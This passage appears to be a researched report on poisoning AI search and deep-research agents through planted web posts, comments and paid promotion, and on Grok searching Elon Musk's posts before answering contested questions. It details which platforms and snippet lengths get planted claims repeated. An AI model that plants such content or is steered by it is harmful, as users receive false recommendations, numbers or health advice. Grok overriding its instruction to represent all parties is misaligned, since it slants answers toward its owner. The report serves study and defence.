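| None | +0.230 [+0.124 to +0.335] | +0.373 [+0.260 to +0.483] | −0.197 [−0.301 to −0.086] | −0.325 [−0.429 to −0.215] |
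| Balanced evidence | +0.086 [−0.014 to +0.190] | +0.153 [+0.057 to +0.249] | +0.024 [−0.067 to +0.120] | +0.038 [−0.062 to +0.144] |
| Balanced evidence and prompt | +0.014 [−0.068 to +0.092] | +0.024 [−0.067 to +0.113] | −0.024 [−0.096 to +0.052] | +0.019 [−0.049 to +0.095] |

Most of the reduction in lean came from balancing the evidence. At the higher dose in the pro corpus, balancing still left a clear lean, most of which the prompt then removed. With the complete method, every interval includes 0, so the test no longer detects a lean, although a small one could remain. The prompt alone was much less effective, leaving scores of +0.256 and −0.291 at the higher dose, because a prompt can't supply arguments that the model never received.

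Choosing varied documents is a poor substitute for choosing documents from both sides. Yang and colleagues also tried maximal marginal relevance, a standard method that avoids picking passages similar to those already picked. In the con corpus, it selected slightly fewer planted documents than balancing did (0.90 per question against 0.99), but the answers still leaned to −0.148 [−0.263 to −0.038]. Five documents can contain five different arguments for the same side, and unplanted documents favour one side too. In the pro corpus, the two methods did not clearly differ.

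The complete method did little harm when nobody was attacking. GPT-5.4 rated the answers' coverage of the relevant arguments at 4.5 out of 5, up from 4.0, and its accuracy ratings barely changed.

### Mistakes about who is on which side

The classifier labelled about 90% of the planted documents correctly. But each question uses five documents, so in 23% to 31% of cases at least one had the wrong label.

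The defence made things worse on a question about electronic voting. Two planted documents supported voting machines by attacking online voting. The classifier detected the hostile tone but not what it was aimed at, so it labelled both as con. They took the two places reserved for opposing documents, and the model received four documents in favour, one neutral and none against. All four in favour were planted, whereas the undefended system had passed on only three planted documents. An attacker who knew about the classifier might write documents like this on purpose, but Yang and colleagues didn't test that.

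On birth control, the classifier made no errors in the five documents it selected, but it found no neutral document among the top 50. The system filled the empty place with the next document in the ranking, which was a third one in favour, and the answer still favoured birth control. The town-centre database would have the same problem, since all ten of its arguments take a side.

The quota also depends on there being two sides, and whoever words the question decides what those sides are and therefore what counts as balance. A town could close its centre only at weekends, charge drivers to enter, or exempt disabled residents and delivery vans. Sorting these proposals into "for closure" and "against closure" could leave out the compromise most residents prefer.

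### Where balance misleads

Yang and colleagues chose questions with no single accepted answer, so a score near 0 was a sensible target. It would be the wrong target for a question the evidence has settled. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible despite a clear consensus or evidence for one side. It notes that the habit often comes from a sincere wish to be fair, which works for opinions and interpretations but not for facts that people can check.

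A quota of two documents per side is poorly suited to one of Wu and Saxena's own examples, the question of whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents. In the planted passage, several parents report fatigue in their children after vaccination. Such reports can be true, but the case for safety rests on clinical trials and on monitoring across millions of doses. The quota would give the parents' reports as many places as the trials.

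The balancing rule could even help an attacker. If nearly every good page on a question agrees, the rule will search down to rank 50 for two that don't, so an attacker who had planted two dissenting pages would no longer need to get them into the top five.

Models may resist some of this pressure. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models on questions of scientific consensus, and none retreated towards false balance when the user was sceptical. Llama used about three times as much language affirming the consensus when challenged this way. These results may not apply to a quota, which changes the evidence instead of only adding pressure as a sceptical user does.

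Slanted text in the context seems to have more effect. In one experiment in *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), a model on its own rejected 189 of 200 claims and was neutral on ten. After the researchers injected content supporting the claims, it rejected 75 and was neutral on 69. If the original rejections were right, each change from rejection to neutral is a partial success for the attacker, even though the neutral answer may look more balanced.

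Balance is a reasonable aim when the evidence is mixed, or when people who accept the same facts would still disagree, as they might about how much inconvenience cleaner air is worth. But many policy questions also involve factual questions that have a good answer. A town can measure whether closing the centre would reduce pollution, and if ten sound studies find that it would and one weak study finds that it wouldn't, a fair summary should reflect that. A system could balance the arguments about values and weigh the factual evidence by its quality, but it would first have to separate the two, which a classifier that only labels documents as pro, con or neutral cannot do.

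## Ordinary web posts in live AI search

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published a page on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". It ranked him first in a South Dakota contest that never took place. The other entrants were real reporters who had given permission and a few invented ones. Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's Gemini app and its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, used the page's text almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not present the ranking as fact, or at least not as quickly.

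The services search the open web, so Germain did not need access to anyone's database. The page also had no competition, because almost nobody had ever searched for hot-dog-eating journalists.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a rival ranking with herself in first place, but the AI still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because other pages had repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC article about the hoax. That article said the claim was false, but a retriever could still score it as highly as an endorsement. Gizmodo later found that Google's overview no longer named any champion, and that ChatGPT, when pressed, traced the claim to a single misleading or humorous source.

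One reporter's joke doesn't show how often this works. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the same route on ten services in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. The study was led from Fudan University in Shanghai and will appear at the NDSS security conference in 2027.

### Which sites the services cite

To work out where to publish, the researchers put 120 questions to each service in March 2026, 30 each on products, technical documentation, news, and experience or opinion. About half the questions were in Chinese and half in English. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites. Grok supplied more than a third of the citations, averaging 52 per question, while Qwen averaged fewer than seven.

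Some services relied heavily on a few sites. The 20 most-cited sites received 70.8% of the citations from Wenxin, Baidu's service, but only 20.5% of those from DeepSeek. Wenxin's most-cited site was Baijiahao, a publishing platform that Baidu also owns, with a fifth of its citations. ChatGPT's was Wikipedia, with 3.2%. Google and Grok both cited Reddit most.

Three of the services often cited their owners' sites. ByteDance's sites received 25.9% of the citations from its service Doubao, 13.5 times their share on the other services. The ratio was 13.7 for Baidu's sites on Wenxin and 6.3 for Tencent's sites on Yuanbao. These figures don't establish deliberate favouritism, because a company may find its own sites the easiest to index.

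On average, ordinary users could publish on about eight of the ten sites that an AI search service cited most. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts and post on 22 such platforms. The barriers to both steps were low or medium at 15 of them, and 18 had no visible review or one that took minutes. Reddit was harder, because new users need a record of well-received posts and moderators delete many posts. These counts don't measure how much of the cited material ordinary users wrote, since a cited YouTube video, for example, may come from a broadcaster.

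The researchers call this mismatch a citation–governance gap. The AI service chooses which sites to cite, but another company controls who can publish on them. Neither checks posts with the other's use in mind.

### Being linked and being repeated

In April the researchers published 27 articles across nine platforms, with one article on each of three topics per platform. The first topic was the Cactus Gravity Protocol, an invented engineering method that supposedly reduced bubble formation in fuel tanks by 94.7% in simulated microgravity. The second was the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The third was an invented ergonomic keyboard.

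Every article contained markers, which are made-up names, report numbers or precise figures. The researchers checked beforehand that these appeared neither in the services' answers nor in web searches. They then asked each service five questions per topic every day for a week and calculated two rates:

- Cite rate = answers that link to one of the articles / all answers
- Marker appearance rate = answers that repeat a planted detail / all answers

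Eight of the ten services linked to the articles on the invented protocol within seven days. The table gives both rates for that topic, measured from the day each service first linked to an article.

| Service | Answers counted | Linked to an article | Repeated a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Grok | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Doubao | 35 | 86% | 66% |
| Kimi | 20 | 65% | 50% |
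| Wenxin | 25 | 64% | 48% |
| Google AI | 33 | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 35 | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 35% | 10% |
| Qwen | – | never | – |
| DeepSeek | – | never | – |

These rates exclude the services that never found the articles and the days before the other services found them. Over the whole week and all three topics, 17.5% of the 1,004 answers linked to one of the articles and 7.5% repeated a planted detail.

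Counting links alone would greatly exaggerate how far the articles steered Perplexity and Google, because a link doesn't show that an article affected the answer. Perplexity linked to the articles in 13 answers but repeated no planted details. Google linked to them in 15 and repeated a detail in two. On Doubao, however, most answers that linked to an article probably also drew on its text.

Even a repeated detail is only partial evidence of steering. Counting repeats would include an answer that quoted the 94.7% in order to question it, but would miss one that adopted an article's general view without its invented details. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the answers endorsed the claims or whether readers believed them, and they say they have not demonstrated reliable control over arbitrary answers.

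### Why topics with little coverage are easiest

The articles on the other two topics mostly failed to influence answers. Each topic had at most 350 answers over the week. The services linked to the articles in 129 answers about the invented protocol, 31 about the keyboard and 16 about junior programmers. Once a service had started linking, planted details appeared in 66 answers about the protocol, four about the keyboard and three about programmers. Only three services ever linked to the keyboard articles, and only three to the articles on programmers. Qwen, which had ignored the protocol articles, linked to the keyboard articles in 20 of 35 answers but repeated a planted detail only once.

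The planted articles are the only pages on the web that mention the Cactus Gravity Protocol, so they don't have to displace other pages from the top-k, and the model has no prior knowledge of the topic to weigh against them. Established sites already offer many answers to a question about junior programmers, so a new article has to displace one of them and then compete with the others for influence on the answer. In the SMeL Test, too, models were far more likely to repeat a poor source when they had no better one.

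The keyboard is harder to explain, since it was as new to the web as the protocol. However, the queries were shoppers' questions about what would suit a certain use, how the options compared and what to buy, and real keyboards have plenty of reviews. The outcome probably depends on how many good pages fit the question, not on how new the subject is. Liu and colleagues warn that their three topics differed in several ways at once, so they can't isolate one cause.

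Posts about invented products can also influence answers. The researchers tried ten more made-up subjects, including a smart door latch, a toy, a theme park and a late-night soymilk stall, with only three posts for each. Nine of the ten produced at least one link or repeated detail within a week, though this is a lenient test with 210 answers per subject. The overall rates were still substantial, with 32.4% of all answers linking to a post and 28.8% repeating a planted detail, even counting the services that never picked up the posts. The rates were 22% and 17% for the latch, and highest for a community photography project, at 58% and 56%. The one failure was an aroma storage box, apparently because the services confused its name with something else. In October 2026, the radio programme Marketplace described another success, in which a researcher invented a deodorant brand and ChatGPT recommended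 it over real ones.

In these ten cases, the services repeated planted details nearly as often as they linked to the posts, so the wide gap between the two rates for the protocol doesn't hold for every topic. A person asking about a soymilk stall wants to know its price and opening hours, which a post about the stall gives, whereas an answer can explain an engineering method without citing a report number.

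All of this evidence comes from invented subjects, which have no true answer for the posts to overturn, so we can't infer much from it about whether three posts could make ChatGPT describe a well-known medicine as dangerous. The results are more worrying for real subjects with few pages about them, such as a new company or a small clinic. Germain similarly advises users that an AI answer about Plato's ideas will usually be good because countless sources agree, but that they should be more careful with product recommendations, local businesses and recent news.

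### Where to publish, and how often

The choice of site strongly affected whether a post appeared in an answer. Liu and colleagues wrote pairs of matching articles about five remote travel destinations, and published one of each pair on a platform that the services often cite and the other on a platform that they rarely or never cite. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited platform appeared in an answer first. The best of the rarely cited platforms needed 20 posts to appear at all. On a self-hosted WordPress site, even 40 posts had no effect within a week.

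Germain's personal website worked within a day, which seems to contradict this. But Germain is an established reporter, and he says the site gets little traffic, not that it was new. His page was also the only source on its subject, while the destinations were real places that other pages already described. Neither test separates the effect of a site's reputation from the effect of having no competing sources.

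More posts on a good platform were also associated with more citations, with diminishing returns. On Sohu, a Chinese news and publishing site, one article received 24 citations across the ten services, five received 65 and 20 received 128. Each number of articles was tested with a different invented subject, which may explain some of the difference.

The researchers deleted all 27 of their original articles after 11 days and kept asking questions for four more days. Doubao still cited the deleted articles about the protocol on each of those four days, perhaps from stored copies. A false post can therefore still appear in answers after a platform promptly removes it, and a user who follows the citation may find nothing to check.

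### Generative engine optimisation

Companies have long adjusted their websites to rank higher in search results, a practice called search engine optimisation. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the equivalent for AI answers. The name comes from a 2024 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues, which studied how a page's wording affects its visibility in the generated answer when the service is already considering that page. The term now also covers getting the service to consider a page in the first place. Much of this is legitimate. For example, a hotel that states its check-in time clearly so that an assistant can find it is practising GEO, and this helps its guests.

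Liu and colleagues followed advice from this field in their own articles by using short paragraphs, questions with answers, and statistics or quotations that suggested authority. They published no plain versions for comparison, so their results don't show whether the style helped. Similar touches did not make paragraphs more persuasive in the tests by Wan and colleagues. However, a live service must find and select a page before its model reads it, and style might matter more at that stage.

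The researchers found 13 companies that sell GEO or related services, with advertised prices from $29 to $2,500 a month in the English-speaking market. Most offer to monitor AI answers and write content, and some also post on public platforms for the client. These are the sellers' own descriptions, so they don't show that the services work.

To follow one sale, the researchers invented an imaging technique called PedoSAT and approached a vendor as scientists who wanted publicity for a recent publication. They chose the cheapest option, at $14, and the payment went through at 18:16. By 18:44 the vendor had rewritten the material into 13 posts on five Chinese platforms, four of which the AI services often cite. At 19:44 Doubao answered a question about PedoSAT with a link to one of the posts and planted details that no service had given before the purchase.

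This is a single case, with one vendor and one confirmed service, and it used the easiest kind of subject, one with no competing pages. It proves that a customer can buy this route for the price of a lunch, but it doesn't show how likely a hair clinic would be to displace well-known rivals.

Businesses do seem to influence some answers on competitive subjects. Gizmodo reports that AI answers about the best hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and the best companies for gold retirement accounts drew on press releases from the companies they recommended. In another of Germain's examples, an AI repeated a brand's false claim that its cannabis gummies had no side effects. Germain also mentions a study of searches for the best product of some kind, in which ChatGPT cited a list by a company that ranked itself first about 44% of the time. Those lists may be the only pages that compare every product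 in a small market, which would again make them hard to avoid.

### Fake support numbers

In September 2026, three Israeli security researchers reported that scammers were using the same route to plant false customer-service numbers where AI search would find them. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* gives the example of a person who asks how to cancel a flight and receives a number that looks official. The person who answers the call sounds professional and offers real help, but charges far more than the airline does. The researchers counted 374 targeted brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase.

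The scammers post on social media and on government and university websites, and they write the numbers with emojis and unusual characters to get past filters. Thousands of new posts appear each day. As with the deleted Fudan articles, archived copies keep supplying the false numbers after a site removes the originals.

Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*, a Serbian report on the same campaign, adds that the researchers rang some of the numbers. The people who answered offered help with a flight booking or a bank account, and the conversation could then turn to the caller's card details. Nobody knows how many people have lost money. The figure of 374 counts brands that scammers have targeted, whether or not an AI service has given out a false number for them. The method was already working before this campaign came to light. An earlier report by the security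 company Aurascape, covered by Gizmodo, found scam numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews.

The scam probably still fits the rule about little coverage, even though airlines and banks are among the most widely covered companies in the world. A company that steers customers towards its app may have very few pages that give a phone number for a particular problem, while a scammer can publish hundreds that match the question exactly.

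### Google's rule and the companies' replies

Google now names this practice in its spam policies for websites, which define spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as well as the older offence of manipulating rankings. Sites that break the policies may rank lower or disappear from the results. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, dates the wording to 15 May 2026. Google's *Latest documentation updates* (2026) describes the change as a clarification that the existing policies apply to all of Search, and according to Ticong (2026), in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, Google says it was already enforcing them.

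The definition depends on the publisher's intent, which a page rarely reveals. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for signs such as accounts that suddenly change subject, or similar posts that appear on several platforms at nearly the same time. The $14 purchase fits both signs, since the vendor's accounts had previously posted about unrelated trades and all 13 posts went up within 28 minutes. The researchers have not tested such a filter, and an honest company that announces a product everywhere on the same morning could look much the same.

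One of Google's more specific rules targets outside content published on a site mainly to benefit from that site's good ranking. Google lists forums and press-release services among the examples that do not break this rule, though paid posts there could still fall under the general definition or the ban on mass-produced pages. The trade publication Search Engine Journal says it is unclear how Google separates mentions a brand has earned from those it has arranged. The policy covers only Google Search, so it does not bind people who write posts for ChatGPT or Doubao to find.

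Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to all ten services. Six, including ChatGPT and Google AI, acknowledged the findings and indicated that they would consider them in future improvements.

Companies were less receptive to the researchers who found the fake support numbers. Google classed misleading AI answers as "out of scope" for the programme that rewards people who report security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Even if a false bank number appears in only one answer out of ten, it can reach many customers. Liu and colleagues dealt with the same variation by repeating their questions every day and reporting the share of answers affected, and a company could test for fake phone numbers in the same way.

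## A short comment on a page that research agents keep reading

The vendor who promoted PedoSAT published 13 new posts and had to wait for an AI service to find one. An attacker can avoid much of that uncertainty by commenting on a page that AI systems already read. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech tested this on deep-research agents in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, released in May 2026 and since revised.

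The researchers found that on many topics, a deep-research agent's searches keep returning the same few pages, including some that anyone can edit or comment on. An attacker may therefore not need to know what the agent will search for, and running dozens of searches may not dilute the influence of a single source.

### The same pages for different questions

The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The topics included brunch in Detroit, antivirus software, cryptocurrency and cancelling an Xfinity internet contract. All three agents searched Google and used GPT-4o-mini to write their reports. The researchers then counted the pages from eight sites that host user-generated content, such as Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia.

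A page is useful to an attacker if it turns up for many questions on a topic. Its recurrence is the share of related questions for which the agent retrieves it:

ρ(u; Q) = (questions in Q for which the agent retrieves page u) / (all questions in Q)

For example, OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing a Roomba with a Dyson, so the video's recurrence is 1. In the table, a recurring page is a user-generated page that an agent retrieved for at least two questions on the same topic.

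| Agent | Pages retrieved per question | User-generated share | Recurring pages | Topics with a recurring page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 12.5 | 16.7% | 54 | 10 of 11 |
| STORM | 28.4 | 18.7% | 163 | 11 of 11 |
| OmniThink | 5.9 | 23.4% | 40 | 10 of 11 |

More than half of each agent's user-generated pages came from Reddit. STORM and Co-STORM had 37 recurring pages in common, so a comment on one of them could reach users of both. Searches about cancelling Xfinity produced the most recurring pages. Searches about weight-loss supplements produced at most one per agent, probably because health authorities and similar sites dominate the results.

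Two questions is a low threshold, and GPT-5.1 produced most of the questions on each topic by rewording a few originals. Pages would probably recur less often if the questions came from unrelated people. The researchers also drew their topics from a list of subjects where they expected community advice to matter and manipulation to do harm, so the figures describe the topics an attacker would choose rather than the average question.

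### Changing only what the agent receives

Posting fake recommendations on Reddit would have misled real people, so the researchers built a simulation called GEOSTORM, which sits between the agent and the search engine and leaves the live web unchanged. When a search returns a targeted page, GEOSTORM adds the planted text to that page's content before the agent receives it. If no search returns the page, the agent's input stays the same.

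Reddit blocks the simple requests these agents use to fetch pages, so the agents normally receive only a Reddit thread's search snippet, the 25 or so words a search engine shows under a link. In the main experiment, the researchers added about 13 words to the snippet of one page per topic. Each addition promoted an invented business or product.

One planted sentence recommended Sol Azteca, a restaurant that does not exist, for Mexican food near Austin. Co-STORM's report listed several real restaurants and then called Sol Azteca "highly recommended", citing the Reddit thread that contained the planted sentence.

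### Exposure and mention

The attack has to pass two stages. First, a search must return the targeted page with the planted text, which the researchers call exposure. Then the report must name the invented product, which they call a mention. No report named a product without exposure, so

Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention given exposure]

For Co-STORM, this gives 0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307, so about 31% of all its reports named the product.

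| Agent | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention, all runs | Targeted page cited, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 60.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% | 55.2% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% | 34.4% |

According to the study's abstract, 38% to 51% of the reports cited the planted text. The results show that this range is instead the share of reports that mentioned the product when the agent had been exposed to the text. Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports named the product and 34% to 61% cited the targeted page. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, repeats the abstract's claim.

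Mentions measure harm better than citations do. The researchers chose pages that the agents already retrieved often, so an agent might have cited the same page without any planted text.

Targeting more pages usually raised exposure. With three pages per topic, STORM's exposure rose to 87.5%, and the share of its reports that named the product rose to 45.8%. When the researchers planted text throughout a forum, OmniThink's exposure rose to 86.4%, but the share of exposed reports that named the product fell to 23.1%. Overall, 20.0% of OmniThink's reports named the product, slightly fewer than with a single page.

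The agents also differ in how they select text. Co-STORM stores every retrieved snippet as evidence, and cited the targeted page in every exposed run. OmniThink keeps only the three passages that best match each section of its report, which filters out some of the planted text.

After exposure, the agents named a fake roadside-assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports but a fake cryptocurrency in only 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model is more sceptical about unknown currencies. The cryptocurrency's name, BananaCoin, may also have made it less believable.

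A separate test on the Xfinity topic varied the length of the planted text. With about eight words, 15% to 43% of exposed reports named the invented cancellation service, and with about 21 words, 50% to 100% did. Longer texts raised the rate little or not at all. These single-topic figures are rough, since Co-STORM's rate at about 13 words was 72% in this test but 41% on the same topic in the main experiment.

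### From a comment to a snippet

The 13-word result depends on an assumption that favours the attacker. GEOSTORM puts the planted words directly into the snippet, but on the real web the search engine chooses which part of a page to show. A new comment deep in a long thread may never appear in the snippet. If the search engine showed the comment one time in five, Co-STORM's overall mention rate would fall from 31% to about 6%. Moderators might also delete the comment before the search engine indexed it, and the researchers did not test how long such comments survive.

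The attacker in the simulation had other advantages. The researchers picked the targeted pages from each agent's searches on the test questions, and the model that wrote the planted text had seen 80% of those questions. An outsider could run an open-source agent to gather similar information, but would have to guess what real users ask.

A second experiment avoids the snippet assumption by giving the agents full Reddit threads from an archive. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of each of three threads per topic. The end is a poor position for an attacker, because the agents cut long texts short or select passages from them. The table compares these results with those from the snippet test that also used three pages.

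| Agent | Mention given exposure, snippets | Mention given exposure, full threads | Mention in all runs, snippets | Mention in all runs, full threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61.9% | 52.5% | 40.9% | 18.8% |
| STORM | 52.4% | 40.6% | 45.8% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 41.7% | 29.7% | 32.8% | 18.3% |

The planted text still worked, though less often. Co-STORM's overall rate fell the most, mainly because its exposure dropped from 66.1% to 35.7%.

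In their introduction, the researchers describe the planted text as at most 4% of a thread, but by their own definition it was 0.5% to 3.9% of all the words the agent received in a run. The median thread had about 1,000 words, so 130 added words would make up more than a tenth of it. The percentage is low mostly because the agents read so much else, and that other material did not keep the invented names out of the reports.

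In one of these runs, OmniThink wrote that locals consistently highlighted Sol Azteca. It cited the websites of two real restaurants for this claim, while the Reddit thread appeared third in the list of sources. Neither website mentions Sol Azteca, so a reader who followed the two links would not learn where the claim came from.

### A supplement that does not exist

The researchers also tested a subject where a false recommendation could injure someone. They collected 460 questions from Reddit posts about peptides and other substances that people take to improve their health or live longer. Most of these substances are not approved for that use by the US drug regulator. GPT-4o-mini reworded each post as a question to a research agent. The planted snippet was a short testimonial from a supposed user who was disappointed with the original substance and switched to a supposedly better one that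 the researchers had invented.

Co-STORM received the testimonial for 99 of the 460 questions and named the fake substance in 46 reports, or 10%. When it received the testimonial, it named the substance 46.5% of the time, close to its rate on the other topics. The overall rate was lower than on those topics because the questions were more varied, so the targeted page turned up less often.

The 10% figure covers all reports that contain the fake name, a slightly broader group than those that outright recommend the substance. In the published example, the original report said that 19% of a drug's users had not found it effective, based on Drugs.com reviews. The manipulated report attached the fake testimonial to this real statistic, adding that some of these people had switched to the invented substance and done better.

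Companies already appear to be trying something similar. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum on supplements and experimental drugs, were banning new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said companies were using the forum to influence AI search, and also complained of a flood of AI-written material. According to TechSpot, people can still discuss these subjects in weekly group threads.

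Zhang and colleagues say the change followed publicity about their work. The order of events is less clear, because the news site reported the ban a week before it covered the study in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. In their quoted explanation, the moderators blame the companies and do not mention the research.

A moderator told 404 Media about someone who posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app while asking for advice about cholesterol, waited for replies, and then edited the post to add a link to the app. The moderator believes the app's makers were behind it and used bots for some of the comments. A single planted sentence in a busy thread would be much harder to spot. Zhang told the site that moderators can't easily distinguish a planted restaurant tip from a real one, and they could hardly forbid restaurant recommendations. Reddit replied that it has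 long experience removing manipulated content and will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human runs them.

### Three defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to block user-generated sites. The researchers removed all eight from Co-STORM's search results and ran the 176 questions again. The agent did not search for replacements, so it used about two fewer pages per question and made two fewer citations per report. The abstract describes this as degrading the reports, but a grading model's average mark fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

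The researchers argue that such marks mainly reflect how well the model writes and don't capture the value of first-hand accounts. This is plausible. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) points out that people go to online communities for things that official sources rarely offer, such as what living with a diagnosis is like from week to week. A blocklist also has gaps. The eight sites don't include Xfinity's customer forum, which the agents cited in ordinary reports about cancelling.

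Input filtering keeps these sites but screens each text before the agent uses it. A language model could judge each snippet, which would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls if it covered only user-generated pages, and 33% to 61% if it covered everything. The researchers calculated these increases but did not measure how many planted comments the judge would catch or how many honest ones it would reject.

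They tested three detectors that need less compute and rely on how predictable the text is. Given one planted and one ordinary snippet, the best detector identified the planted one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did so only by treating the more fluent snippet as suspicious. The perplexity filter that failed against PoisonedRAG treats less fluent text as suspicious, so here it would remove real users' posts and keep the advertisements.

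Output filtering examines the finished report. The researchers compared each manipulated report with the clean report on the same question, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical texts. The averages were 0.86 to 0.89, while clean reports on different questions within a topic averaged 0.72 to 0.80. A filter that looks for unusual reports would miss the attack, since one added sentence barely changes a long text. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have given a stricter baseline. The researchers also did not try a more specific check, such as whether a recommended restaurant appears anywhere besides the comment that praises it.

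### Commercial agents and newer models

The researchers could not run the attack on OpenAI's or Google's research agents, because those agents retrieve pages on the companies' own servers. Testing them would have meant planting text on the live web. Instead, the researchers asked both agents the same 176 questions and studied their citations.

Google's Gemini Deep Research made 5,157 citations, of which 623 (12.1%) were to user-generated pages. It cited 102 of these pages for at least two questions on the same topic. Only three of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 citations were to user-generated pages.

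This suggests that the attack would have far fewer opportunities in OpenAI's research agent than in Google's, although an agent can also use a page without citing it. Neither figure measures how often a planted comment would succeed. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of attacks on search and research agents, and none tested poisoning from start to finish on a commercial research product.

The model that wrote the reports, GPT-4o-mini, is also well out of date. Luo and colleagues ran a simulation with three newer models, Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3. They invented products in 20 categories, made one product in each category clearly the best, and planted three web pages promoting a worse one. The agents cited these pages in nearly every run, but they made the promoted product their first choice in only 6% of runs when there were few honest pages, and in none when there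 were plenty. Getting a product ranked first is much harder than getting it mentioned, so these results don't show that newer models would leave Sol Azteca out of a list.

A less direct method worked better. One planted page was a buying guide that agreed with the honest reviews but added an invented measure of quality, calling it important and often overlooked. Two other planted pages reported that the attacker's product scored best on this measure. In most runs, the agent then searched for the measure by name. It made the attacker's product its first choice in 16% of runs when there were plenty of honest pages and 28% when there were few.

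A filter for hidden instructions had no effect, because the pages contained none. In tests with Qwen and DeepSeek, telling the agent to rely only on claims with several independent sources cut the attacker's success rate from 20% to 9%. This instruction made the agent miss the best product in 14% of runs without an attack.

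## When the provider favours a source: Grok and its owner's posts

Outsiders who plant restaurant tips or false support numbers have to get their text into somebody else's search results. The company that runs an AI service can favour a source without planting anything, because it trains the model, writes the standing instructions and chooses the search engine. It can also do so by accident. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was looking up Musk's opinions before it answered contested questions.

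### What the search steps showed

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. It is a reasoning model, and its app displayed the steps of its reasoning together with any searches of the web or of X, Musk's social network. Users soon noticed searches for Musk's own posts.

Willison (2025), an independent AI researcher, described one case in the blog post *Grok*. Willison bought a subscription and asked Grok, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only". On this first attempt, Grok searched the web for Musk's stance on the conflict, then searched X for posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. In one displayed step, Grok described this as looking at Musk's views "to see if they guide the answer". The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

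The data scientist Jeremy Howard had asked much the same question a day earlier. Of the 64 citations Grok gave, 54 were about Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that testers also saw Grok search for Musk's views when asked about abortion and US immigration, but not when asked about the best type of mango.

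The news agency AFP ran its own tests for *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025). When AFP asked whether people should colonise Mars, Grok looked up Musk's latest posts and gave his opinion as its main response. When AFP asked who it supported for mayor of New York, Grok found that Musk's recent posts did not mention the election. It still assessed a candidate against Musk's views, noting that a $30 minimum wage could conflict with "Elon's vision".

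The behaviour was inconsistent. In most of AFP's tests, Grok did not cite Musk. Willison also reports that when another user asked the one-word question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran five searches and wrote a long reply with a table of arguments for each side. Several people saw the behaviour on several topics, but nobody measured how often it happened.

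It is also unclear how much Musk's posts changed the answers. The runs that ended in "Israel" and "Palestine" used different sources, but a model can give different answers to the same question even when its sources are the same. None of these demonstrations included an ablation.

### From "what do you think?" to one person's account

The system prompt, the provider's standing instructions to the model, was the obvious place to look for a cause. Grok repeated its prompt when Willison asked, and the text did not mention consulting Musk. Its instructions for controversial questions were to search for sources representing all parties and to assume that subjective views in the media were biased. The instructions for the search tool did not mention Musk either.

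Willison guessed that the model looked up Musk's views when asked for its own because it had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation, which Willison reproduced. xAI said that when the model was asked what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that it was Grok 4 by xAI, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company".

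The same statement describes a second fault of this kind. Grok has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler".

Musk's advantage came from the wording of the search. It was limited to his account, so it could return only his posts, whereas a search for posts about Gaza would have ranked them against many other people's. The retriever worked correctly, and the posts were genuine. As in other agentic systems, the model itself chose where to search, and its choice of Musk's account overrode the instruction to represent all parties.

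### What xAI changed, and what has happened since

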